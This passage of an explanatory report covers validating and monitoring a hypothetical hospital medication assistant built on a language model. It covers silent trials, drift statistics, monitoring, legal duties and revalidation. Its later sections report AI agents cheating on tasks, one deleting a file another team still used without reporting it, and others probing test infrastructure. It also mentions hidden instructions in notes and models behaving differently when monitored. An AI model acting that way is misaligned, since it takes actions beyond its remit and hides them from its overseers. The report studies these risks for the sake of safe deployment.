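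One reason may be that technical scores take little work to produce when the correct answer becomes known on its own. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that silently predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. To check a prediction, the researchers only had to wait for the child to go home. A drafted order can't be checked this way, so silent trials of language models tend to take more work.

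There is little evidence from language models. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026) surveys 46 papers on language tools for emergency departments. Only one collected data alongside live care, and none reported use in an emergency department's workflow. Outside that survey, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes COMPOSER-LLM, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A language model reads the clinical notes when an older model's prediction is uncertain. On 2,500 patient encounters, the system detected 72.1 percent of sepsis cases, and 52.9 percent of its alarms were correct. Tests on new patients gave similar results.

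COMPOSER-LLM also shows why experts should look at individual cases. Reviewers read the charts behind the false alarms and found that 62 percent of those patients had bacterial infections, so many alarms counted as errors may have been useful. However, a rate of 0.0087 false alarms per patient-hour still means about four a day on a ward with 20 patients.

McCradden leads CANAIRI, an international collaboration developing guidance for silent trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), McCradden says such trials should eventually be mandatory, and Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says some of the trials used measures with no clinical value. A rule that required silent trials without setting standards for them might not help much. A hospital could comply by judging 100 drafts and finding no failures, which would only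 show that the failure rate is probably below 3 percent.

### What silence hides

A silent trial can't show whether people will use the system. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) studied SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, during live use in an emergency department. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68 to 30 percent over four weeks. The study covered 1,138 patients in two units, one with the tool and one without, and the average stay was 4.9 hours in both.

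The odds that a doctor would open SHAKED fell by 28 percent with each extra hour on shift. If a doctor had a 68 percent chance of opening it at the start of a shift, the chance would be about 36 percent four hours later. Yesil attributes the drop to fatigue, but this figure alone can't distinguish fatigue from crowding or from doctors deciding that the tool wasn't worth the time. Doctors were more likely to use it for radiology consultations, which suggests that they chose to use it where it helped.

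The safety results are also less reassuring than they seem. With one inappropriate output in 100, the true rate could be as high as about 4.7 percent. The researchers detected no adverse events, but even if all 1,138 patients had been in the unit with SHAKED, the true rate could still be as high as about 26 per 10,000 patients.

Use doesn't always decline. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that finds information and drafts notes in a European university hospital. In a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, 64 percent used it daily. After hospital-wide release, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it in five months, and more than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly, though the average was only about three conversations per user a month. A silent trial of either tool would have measured its accuracy but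 not this difference in use.

Over-trust is more dangerous than disuse. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which Kenyan clinicians used an early version of AI Consult. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8 percent) of the tool's responses, and judged that clinicians had fully adopted this advice in 25 cases and partly adopted it in 42. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

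A silent trial could have found the 115 harmful responses, but it could not have shown that clinicians would resist only 48 of them (42 percent). That rate doesn't predict how many unsafe orders the hospital's pharmacist would stop, because the clinicians were taking advice, while the pharmacist approves drafts. But if the pharmacist also stopped 42 percent instead of the hoped-for 90 percent, about 8.5 unsafe orders a year would reach patients instead of 1.5.

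People can also ignore good advice. In the later randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 AI Consult responses that came with red alerts, the most serious kind. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 284 cases. Since they rated only 82 responses neutral or worse, at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned advice they had rated definitely or mostly safe and appropriate.

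Shadow mode has a further problem with agents that take several steps, because the agent's actions would have changed what came next. Suppose a future version of the assistant could order a kidney test and choose a dose after seeing the result. In shadow mode it can't order the test, so there is no result unless a doctor orders one. Without a result, the team could judge the decision to order the test but not the choice of dose. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* deals with this by simulating the external systems that agents use, but the findings then depend on how realistic the simulation is.

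*AI as an intervention* suggests combining silent trials with off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened under different ones. This could work if doctors ordered a test for some patients but not for other, similar patients. If they never ordered it, the records can't be used to estimate its effect. If they ordered it mainly for sicker patients, the analysis has to adjust for that, or testing may appear to cause harm.

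### From silent trial to live use

Live studies of AI Consult show that evidence of better decisions can be stronger than evidence of healthier patients. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Most of the researchers work for the clinic network or for OpenAI, which supplies the model.

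The randomised trial then measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients and assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Experts rated the notes and treatment plans as better in the AI group.

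This doesn't show that AI Consult has no benefit. Co-author Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary-care illnesses clear up without treatment, so better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. The trial was also too small to detect rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as death and hospitalisation could take more than 100,000 patients. A hospital can't expect to settle such questions before release, so it has to limit harm while it gathers evidence afterwards.

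For high-risk uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a shadow deployment first. Where outputs directly influence users, it suggests a limited rollout with stopping criteria set in advance. The hospital could follow its silent trial with a supervised pilot on one ward, in which another pharmacist checks every approved order before it takes effect. It could separately measure how often pharmacists catch errors by planting some in practice sessions. By the 3/*n* rule, if pharmacists catch all of 30 independent planted errors, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 90 percent under those conditions. This test needs far fewer cases than testing the software against its target, because the permitted failure rate is 1 in 10. However, the pharmacists may be more careful than usual because they know they are in a practice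 session.

A canary release could then send 5 percent of orders, or 20 a day, through the assistant without the extra check. After 30 days and 600 orders without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 200, which is too high to confirm the target. The canary can still reveal a serious fault while few patients are exposed. The hospital might halt the release after any potentially fatal order or if urgent medicines take ten minutes longer than before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises full deployment only after engineers have tested monitoring and rollback (the return to the previous system). The hospital would test rollback by switching the assistant off during a working day and checking that staff can handle all 400 orders without it.

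## Detecting and handling drift after release

A silent trial and a supervised pilot show how the medication assistant performs with the patients, doctors and drugs of those few months, but all three can change later. *Validation is not enough* points out that clinical AI becomes tied to workflows, record systems and documentation habits that keep evolving, so the test conditions rarely persist in real use. In a study cited in *High Time for Pathology AI*, 91 percent of 128 combinations of models and data sets got worse over time. The combinations came from several fields, so the figure is not an estimate for any one kind of medical tool.

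Unlike a single unfamiliar note, drift is a pattern across many orders, so detecting it takes statistics.

### Three kinds of drift

Let *x* be a doctor's note and *y* the correct order for it. Drift can affect three things.

| Kind of drift | What changes | Example in the medication assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | P(*x*), how often each kind of note occurs | The hospital treats more children |
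| Outcome drift | P(*y*), how often each correct order occurs | A flu outbreak makes antiviral orders common |
| Concept drift | P(*y* given *x*), the correct order for a given note | The pharmacy stocks a liquid twice as strong, so "10 ml" means 200 mg instead of 100 |

Input drift and concept drift often occur together. A flu outbreak, for example, changes both the notes and the orders. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives new laboratory instruments as a cause of input drift and updated treatment guidelines as a cause of concept drift.

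Input statistics can't reveal concept drift on its own. The probability of seeing a note together with its correct order is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* given *x*),

and any statistic that uses only the notes depends on the first factor. If doctors go on writing the same notes after the pharmacy switches to the stronger liquid, P(*x*) stays the same and no input test can detect the change, however large the sample. The model still converts 10 ml to 100 mg, so the gate checks half the true dose. A patient whose limit is 150 mg could then receive 200.

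*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows the same effect in simulated data. The researchers weakened the link between two variables in 20 steps. The classifier's precision fell substantially, but two standard tests, applied to each variable separately, never detected a change.

Detecting concept drift requires knowing the correct outputs, or labels, which often arrive late or not at all. A pharmacist's correction provides a label immediately, but only for errors the pharmacist notices. The hospital may learn of the others only when a patient is hurt. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes how a correct prediction that a patient will get worse can look wrong because staff prevented the decline. The review also describes a partial remedy, which is to have a language model extract diagnoses from radiology reports as substitute labels for imaging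 AI. People then investigate disagreements between these labels and the AI's outputs, because the labels can be wrong too.

### Comparing old and new inputs

A two-sample test measures the difference between a reference sample and a recent one and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for one variable at a time. Applied to patients' ages, it finds the age at which the shares of younger patients in the two samples differ most. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many variables at once. Engineers can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and treat success as a sign of drift.

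The result of a KS test depends heavily on sample size. With a reference sample of 12,000 orders and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a test on one day's 400 orders raises an alarm only if the gap is at least about 7 percentage points. With a month's 12,000 orders, a gap of 1.8 points is enough. Neither threshold depends on how much harm the change could do.

The population stability index (PSI) measures the size of a shift rather than its statistical significance. Engineers divide the inputs into groups, and for each group they multiply the change in its share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old. The index is the sum of these products. As an invented example, suppose the hospital also uses the assistant for children, whose share of orders grows from 20 to 30 percent.

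| Patients | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index | Unsafe orders passed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022 | 0.5 |
| Elderly patients | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Children | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041 | 3 |

The index is 0.063, below the customary alarm level of 0.1. But the overall rate of unsafe orders rises from

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.0 per 10,000

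to

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.25 per 10,000.

The assistant now misses its target of 1 per 10,000 and passes about 18 unsafe orders a year instead of 15, without triggering an alarm. Some engineers set the alarm level at 0.2, but if children kept replacing adults, the index wouldn't reach 0.2 until children made up 38 percent of orders. By then the rate would be almost 1.5 per 10,000.

The index can also trigger a false alarm. If 30 percent of orders moved from adults to elderly patients, the index would be 0.48, but the unsafe rate would stay at 1.0 because the two groups have the same error rate.

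A better alarm for this hospital would multiply each group's current share by its error rate and add up the results to forecast the overall error rate, as in the calculation above. This requires a reliable error rate for each group, which can take a long time to measure. When children account for 80 orders a day, a rate of 3 per 10,000 means one unsafe order about every six weeks. The forecast would also be wrong if concept drift changed the groups' error rates.

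### False alarms and sequential tests

Hospitals usually monitor many variables, which causes more false alarms. As with the 20 patient groups compared before release, 20 independent tests a day, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one on 64 percent of days (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 234 days a year. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each test has a 0.25 percent chance of a false alarm. The daily chance of at least one then falls to 4.9 percent, which is still about 18 days a year, and the stricter tests miss more real changes.

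Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 variables. Without drift, PSI with an alarm level of 0.2 raised false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than 2 with batches of 200. Small batches cause false alarms because chance alone changes the share of records in each group. With ten groups per variable and no drift, PSI averages roughly 9 divided by the batch size, or 0.18 for 50 records. When Singh gradually shifted the ages, the KS test detected up to 90 percent of drifting days, while MMD with its default settings detected almost none.

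Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms. However, the detailed results show the same false-alarm counts with and without it, so the experiment is poor evidence for the correction's effect.

A sequential test accumulates evidence from day to day, and its design allows for the fact that somebody keeps looking. One common version is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists among earlier methods for monitoring clinical AI. To detect a tripling of the unsafe rate from 1 to 3 per 10,000, the hospital's chart could work like this:

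1. Start at zero.
2. Add 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3, for each unsafe order that the software passes.
3. Subtract 0.0002 for each safe order, but never go below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 3.

Three unsafe orders within about four days would trigger this alarm, as would four within 17 days. If the orders are independent, the chart detects the tripling in 47 days on average, and raises a false alarm about every 680 days while the rate is still 1 in 10,000. But this requires experts to judge all 400 orders every day. If they judge only a random tenth, the average delay grows to 470 days, during which the software passes about 56 unsafe orders. So the hospital also needs faster signals, even though they are less direct.

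### Do alarms match real losses?

A detector can correctly identify a change in the inputs but provide little information about performance. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines four data sets, including one on hospital readmission for diabetes. Five detectors could easily distinguish the old data from the new in all four, but the loss of accuracy stayed below the paper's threshold for harm, about 4.8 percentage points. These changes were harmless only in the sense that overall accuracy did not drop much, and the threshold would be far too lenient for the medication assistant.

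*Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service* (2026) measured how often detectors missed real drops in performance. The table shows results from one of the data sets, with the paper's own method in the last row.

| Detector | Share of performance drops missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 56% | 190 |
| MMD | 66% | 260 |
| D3 | 73% | 495 |
| STUDD | 96% | 30 |
| SCSD | 2% | 1,650 |
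| MPDD | 29% | 0 |

SCSD caught nearly all the drops but raised more than eight times as many false alarms as ADWIN. The new method had the best balance between catching drops and avoiding false alarms, though its inventors ran the comparison. It still missed more than a quarter of the drops.

D3M, a monitor that needs no labels, is designed to ignore harmless shifts. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), it detected harmful shifts about as well as the best alternatives, and detected all of them with larger samples. On one group of benchmarks, its detection rate varied a lot between runs. A method like this might help the hospital decide which alarms to investigate first, but it can't detect concept drift that leaves the notes unchanged.

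Tests on artificial shifts may also make detectors look better than they are. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set alarm thresholds on shuffled data, which removed patterns over time. On two real data streams in their original order, these thresholds gave false alarms in 68 to 99 percent of runs. Thresholds set on data in the original order removed the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no power to find an added fault. Hospital orders also vary over time, for example on weekends and during flu seasons, so the hospital should set its thresholds on at least a year of its own records in their original order.

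Even correct drift alarms don't always help. Some systems retrain continuously on incoming data and use these alarms to decide when to adapt. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) tested 29 configurations of such systems and found a significant correlation between correct alarms and error in 14. In 12 of these, more correct alarms went with higher error. One possible reason is that adapting too often discards useful learning. The result depended considerably on how a correct alarm was defined, so it is mainly a warning against retraining automatically.

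### Monitoring a language model

The medication assistant's inputs are free text, so the hospital first has to turn them into something it can count. It could track the share of notes on each topic, such as kidney disease or pain relief, the share of notes for which the model refuses to draft an order, and the share of drafts that pharmacists correct.

These shares give fast signals because the events are common. If pharmacists normally correct 4 percent of drafts, or 16 a day, and a fault doubles this to 32, the hospital can notice within a day or two. A fall is harder to interpret, because it could also mean pharmacists are reading the drafts less carefully.

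Changes in what users write can greatly reduce a model's performance. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied 192 real shifts between time periods, user groups and regions. They trained 81 models on a total of 4.68 million prompts and found an average performance loss of 73 percent, even though many of the shifts were moderate. A loss that large is unlikely here, because models trained on one narrow population are probably more fragile than the general-purpose model a hospital would buy. The result is still a good reason to test the assistant again when a ward with different habits starts using it.

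User ratings are another possible signal, but they cover few cases. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports on 13 weeks of use at one hospital. Clinicians rated 14.9 percent of the AI's reports, and 78 percent of the 638 ratings were positive. The clinicians who responded may not have been typical, so a rise in approval could mean that the AI had improved or that dissatisfied clinicians had stopped responding.

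Fixed test prompts can detect another cause of drift, a change in the model itself. Every night, the hospital could run the same 1,000 notes through the assistant and compare the results with earlier ones. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose type of outcome changes between versions, for example from an answer to a refusal. If the type of outcome changes for 12 of the 1,000 notes, the score is 1.2 percent, and someone should read those 12. The score doesn't show whether the changes are bad. It also misses a draft whose dose changes from 5 to 50 milligrams, because both versions gave an answer, so the hospital has to compare the doses too.

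Even then, 1,000 notes are too few to measure rare errors. If the unsafe rate tripled to 3 per 10,000, the hospital would expect only 0.3 unsafe drafts among them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that most of the noise in such tests came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions improved precision more than using a better AI judge. A single overall score would have missed the drift because it affected only some of the dimensions. A few hundred tokens (word pieces) of reasoning before the answer hid most of the drift, so the researchers recommend testing with reasoning both on and off. They studied only two small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

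The third method is expert review of a random sample of recent drafts. If an AI judge marks the drafts first, it can drift too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases and that clinicians also review fresh cases. If the judge can block outputs, the clinicians' sample should include blocked ones. Comparing the results can help the hospital find the cause of any drift.

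| What the hospital sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Drafts for the fixed notes change | The supplier changed the model, or somebody changed its instructions |
| Drafts for the fixed notes stay the same, but experts find more errors in new drafts | The notes or the correct orders changed |
| The judge gives the same stored drafts different scores | The judge changed |

The answer key for the fixed notes can also go out of date. After the pharmacy switches to the stronger liquid, the key would still list 100 mg as correct for "10 ml". Pharmacists should check the key whenever the stock or a treatment guideline changes.

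### What else to monitor

Unsafe orders are only one of the things that can change after release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. They held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The middle column applies their categories to the medication assistant.

| Category | What the hospital could monitor | A reported gap or barrier |
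|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Unsafe orders passed, by patient group | Too few reliable correct answers to compare with |
| Operations | Drafting time and outages | Logs scattered across separate systems |
| Human factors | How often pharmacists correct drafts | Too little research on how people and AI affect each other over time |
| Security | Hidden instructions in notes | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
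| Compliance | Whether staff keep the records the law requires | Complex and changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Medication errors across all hospitals that use the assistant | Few agreed measures of benefit to people |

Rao and colleagues also report a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods, and uncertainty about how often to monitor and who should do it. One workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" An interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, describes a similar problem. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and examples from published work but did not test any methods, so their categories are more useful for spotting omissions than for choosing a detector.

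### Why counts need exposure

A hospital that logs more incidents this month than last may simply have used the assistant more. In the self-driving records that Pan and colleagues reanalysed, Waymo had more disengagements than Zoox but a lower rate per mile. Those records date from 2017 to 2019 and don't describe today's cars, but the need to account for usage still applies.

The same analysis estimates how each company's rate per mile changed from month to month.

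| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. Waymo seemed to improve slightly under the usual assumption that disengagements happen independently. But the variance of its monthly disengagement counts was about twice what that assumption implies, which makes the margin of error about 1.4 times larger. Pan and colleagues therefore conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring rather than reported progress.

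For the medication assistant, exposure is the number of orders checked. If auditors find three unsafe orders among 12,000 in March and four among 24,000 in April, the count has risen but the rate has fallen from 2.5 to 1.7 per 10,000. With so few events, the fall could easily be due to chance.

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm is useful only if somebody has already decided how to respond. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, recommends specifying five things for every monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often to update it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person in charge. In the example with children, the assumption could be that they make up about 20 percent of orders. The signal could be their share over the past seven days, updated daily, with a threshold of 22 percent to allow for random variation. If the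 share rose above that, pharmacists would write children's orders by hand from the next day until the chief pharmacist decided otherwise.

Suppose pharmacists find two unsafe drafts for children in one week. Staff first check whether either child received the wrong dose, then search recent orders for the same error. Even if the software exactly met its target, it would pass two or more unsafe orders in about 3 percent of weeks, so the two drafts don't prove that anything has changed. But waiting for proof could expose more children to the fault. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends finding out whether such a signal comes from a different mix of patients or from a technical change, because the remedies differ.

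Meanwhile, the hospital can restrict the assistant. With the invented error rates, excluding children's orders would cut the overall rate to 0.5 per 10,000, but if these orders make up 30 percent of the total, pharmacists would have to write 120 a day by hand. Pan and colleagues suggest matching the response to the severity of the risk, from extra logging through pausing, human confirmation and blocking to isolating the system. A single misspelt ward name might need only a log entry, whereas a possibly fatal overdose would justify switching off the affected function immediately.

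Rolling back to an earlier version helps if the supplier's update caused the fault, but not if the patients or the pharmacy's stock changed. The supplier may withdraw the old version, so the hospital should find out in advance how long it will be available. If there is no safe version to return to, pharmacists have to write the orders by hand.

The team can then repair the cause. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as one option after an investigation, not an automatic response to every shift. For the stronger liquid, correcting the conversion table would be quicker and easier to check than retraining. Pan and colleagues recommend comparing failure rates before and after each repair, which can take a long time when errors are rare. At 120 children's orders a day, the hospital would need 83 days without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate for children was below its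 old level of 3 per 10,000. The repaired system also needs new approval before it returns to full use.

Finally, the hospital reports the incident to the supplier, the affected patients and, where the law requires it, the regulator. The report should include the model version, the input, the draft and the pharmacist's decision, so that other hospitals can look for the same fault.

### Legal duties in the US and the EU

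In the US, the main duty is to report harm. The medical device reporting rules, 21 CFR Part 803, generally give manufacturers 30 calendar days, or five working days in some urgent cases, to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules apply to the medication assistant only if it legally counts as a medical device, and some decision-support software does not.

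A gradual rise in errors may not be reported until it causes a dangerous malfunction or an injury. Planned monitoring could reveal it earlier, but *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9 percent of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after release. For further expectations, *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) refers readers to 2025 guidance from the FDA on change control and from the EU on surveillance.

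EU law requires more active monitoring. Under Article 83 of the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must run a surveillance system for every device, in proportion to its risk. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* explains that the system must actively collect and assess data on quality, performance and safety throughout the device's life. This duty already applies, whether or not the device contains AI.

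The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, but lawmakers postponed many of them in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Main high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Main high-risk rules for AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices |

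The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by then generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

The start date of the AI Act's own monitoring duties is less clear. Article 72 covers monitoring after release and Article 73 covers reporting serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in Annex I products, because the postponement does not cover these articles. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk don't apply until 2028, so it is uncertain how much force the two articles have before then. A supplier that sets up monitoring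 now doesn't have to guess which date applies.

None of these EU laws specifies which drift statistic a hospital should use. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* notes that the device regulation gives no details on monitoring algorithms for drift. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* finds no suitable measures for free-text output in either the device rules or the AI Act, and suggests at least re-scoring a local reference set on a schedule. A hospital buying a language model should therefore agree on measures, alarm levels and deadlines with its supplier before signing the contract.

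## Keeping evidence valid when the system or its use changes

Monitoring can show that the medication assistant has got worse, but before each change the hospital also has to decide which of its old test results still count. Any plan that spreads checks over several phases assumes that earlier evidence still holds later. This depends on three premises:

1. The configuration in use is the one the hospital tested, including the model, its instructions, the rules and the connections.
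2. The operating conditions are still like those of the tests.
3. The system behaves in use as it did under test.

### Is it still the same configuration?

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, whereas AI developers keep retraining models, updating data and adding tools. A supplier may also update a model without telling a hospital that uses it. Instructions, searchable documents and connected tools also affect how a language model behaves, so any judgement of its safety has to take them into account.

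The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the safety-testing company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows how much behaviour differs between models. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

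| Supplier | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

The reports on the two Gemini 4 models are dated only six days apart. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so small gaps mean little. For example, an agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8 percent. But the gap between 8.0 and 62.8 percent is too large to ignore, and a hospital that switched from one Google model to another couldn't rely on its earlier test results. The scenarios don't involve copying doses, so the figures can't be used to predict the medication assistant's error rate.

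A newer model's higher general ability isn't enough to predict whether it will cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on its capability.

Even rewording a system's instructions can change its behaviour. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more, and cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure. Each model tried each task only once per set of instructions (1,518 runs in total), so a single task moves a model's rate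 by more than 4 percentage points. The four increases may therefore be partly chance, but the average fall is much clearer.

The usual approach is to work out what a change affects and gather again only the evidence that depends on the affected parts. The table shows this for the invented medication assistant. The document collection is a hypothetical addition, a set of drug guides that the model can search while drafting an order.

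| Change | Requirements | Design | Verification | Validation | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | No repeat | No repeat | Repeat all tests of the model | Run in shadow mode for a week | Reset the normal levels of refusals and corrections |
| New document collection | Decide who keeps the documents current | Plan for conflicting documents and hidden instructions | Repeat the model's tests and add notes on the new topics | Run in shadow mode | Check for outdated documents |
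| Supplier's model update | No repeat | Check that the output form and fallbacks still work | Repeat all tests of the model | Repeat the silent trial and the pharmacists' sessions | Reset the normal levels and keep the old version ready |
| Rule change | Compare the new rule with the hazard log | Look for conflicts with other rules | Redo the proof, but keep the model's own test results | Review orders that the old and new rules treat differently | Watch how many orders the gate blocks |
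| New user group | Repeat the hazard analysis | Check every barrier for the new group | Test on the group's own notes | Run a silent trial and sessions with the new staff | Report the group's results separately |

A new user group requires the most work, even though the software stays the same, because it affects the requirements and everything that follows from them. The week in shadow mode after a prompt edit covers 2,800 orders. If none of them is unsafe, the true rate of unsafe orders could still be about 11 per 10,000. The week can therefore reveal only serious faults, and the hospital has to rely mainly on the repeated tests.

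Repeating a test can sometimes reuse work from the earlier one. Suppose the supplier updates the model and the hospital runs the new version on the same 30,000 old notes. If 29,400 drafts are identical to the earlier ones, the pharmacists' judgements of those drafts still apply, so they only have to read the other 600. At two minutes each, this takes 20 hours instead of 1,000. If none of the 30,000 drafts is unsafe, the hospital has the same evidence from old notes for the new version as it had for the old one. This works only if the correct orders haven't changed and nobody used these notes to adjust the new version.

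The test must also stay fixed while the system changes. *AIVV* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes software that detects faults in a simulated underwater vehicle and updates itself after false alarms. It sensibly tries each update on a temporary copy first. But the copy only has to accept the reading that caused the false alarm, and the update may widen the alarm limit, so it could pass simply by loosening the test.

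### Changes approved in advance

US law lets the FDA approve a medical device together with a plan for changing it, so the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. Under FDA guidance reissued in August 2025, this "predetermined change control plan" should have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests with pass criteria, and how updates reach users. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the manufacturer can't use the plan for a change that fails its tests.

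If the medication assistant counted as a medical device, its manufacturer could plan to add new drug names and specify a test for each. An unexplained update from the language model's supplier would be much harder to include in that plan, because the FDA wants planned changes to be specific and the manufacturer to be able to verify and validate them.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

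Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the provider planned for it and on its effects, not on how much code changes. A one-line prompt edit could be a substantial modification if it gave the assistant a new purpose, while replacing the model might not be if the provider had planned for it. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Once the high-risk rules apply to medical devices in 2028, a hospital that extended an adults-only assistant to children could therefore become legally responsible for the whole system.

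Both laws make planning worthwhile, but the FDA approves the plan, whereas under the AI Act the plan is part of the provider's assessment and documentation. Neither arrangement shows that a particular update is safe, so the manufacturer still has to run the planned tests. A plan with weak tests would let poor updates through faster.

### Are the operating conditions still the same?

Conditions can change while the software stays the same, and drift detectors pick up only some of these changes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new attack methods can make safeguards inadequate even if a model's capabilities stay constant. If the medication assistant resisted 500 known attacks in January, that result is still true in December, but it no longer supports the claim that hidden instructions can't change a dose.

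Stelling and colleagues also scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18 percent, and some companies appeared to have weakened their commitments without clear justification. The policies concern catastrophic risks, so the scores don't show how a company would treat a hospital customer. Still, a hospital that relies on a promise, such as 60 days' notice before a model update, should put it in the contract.

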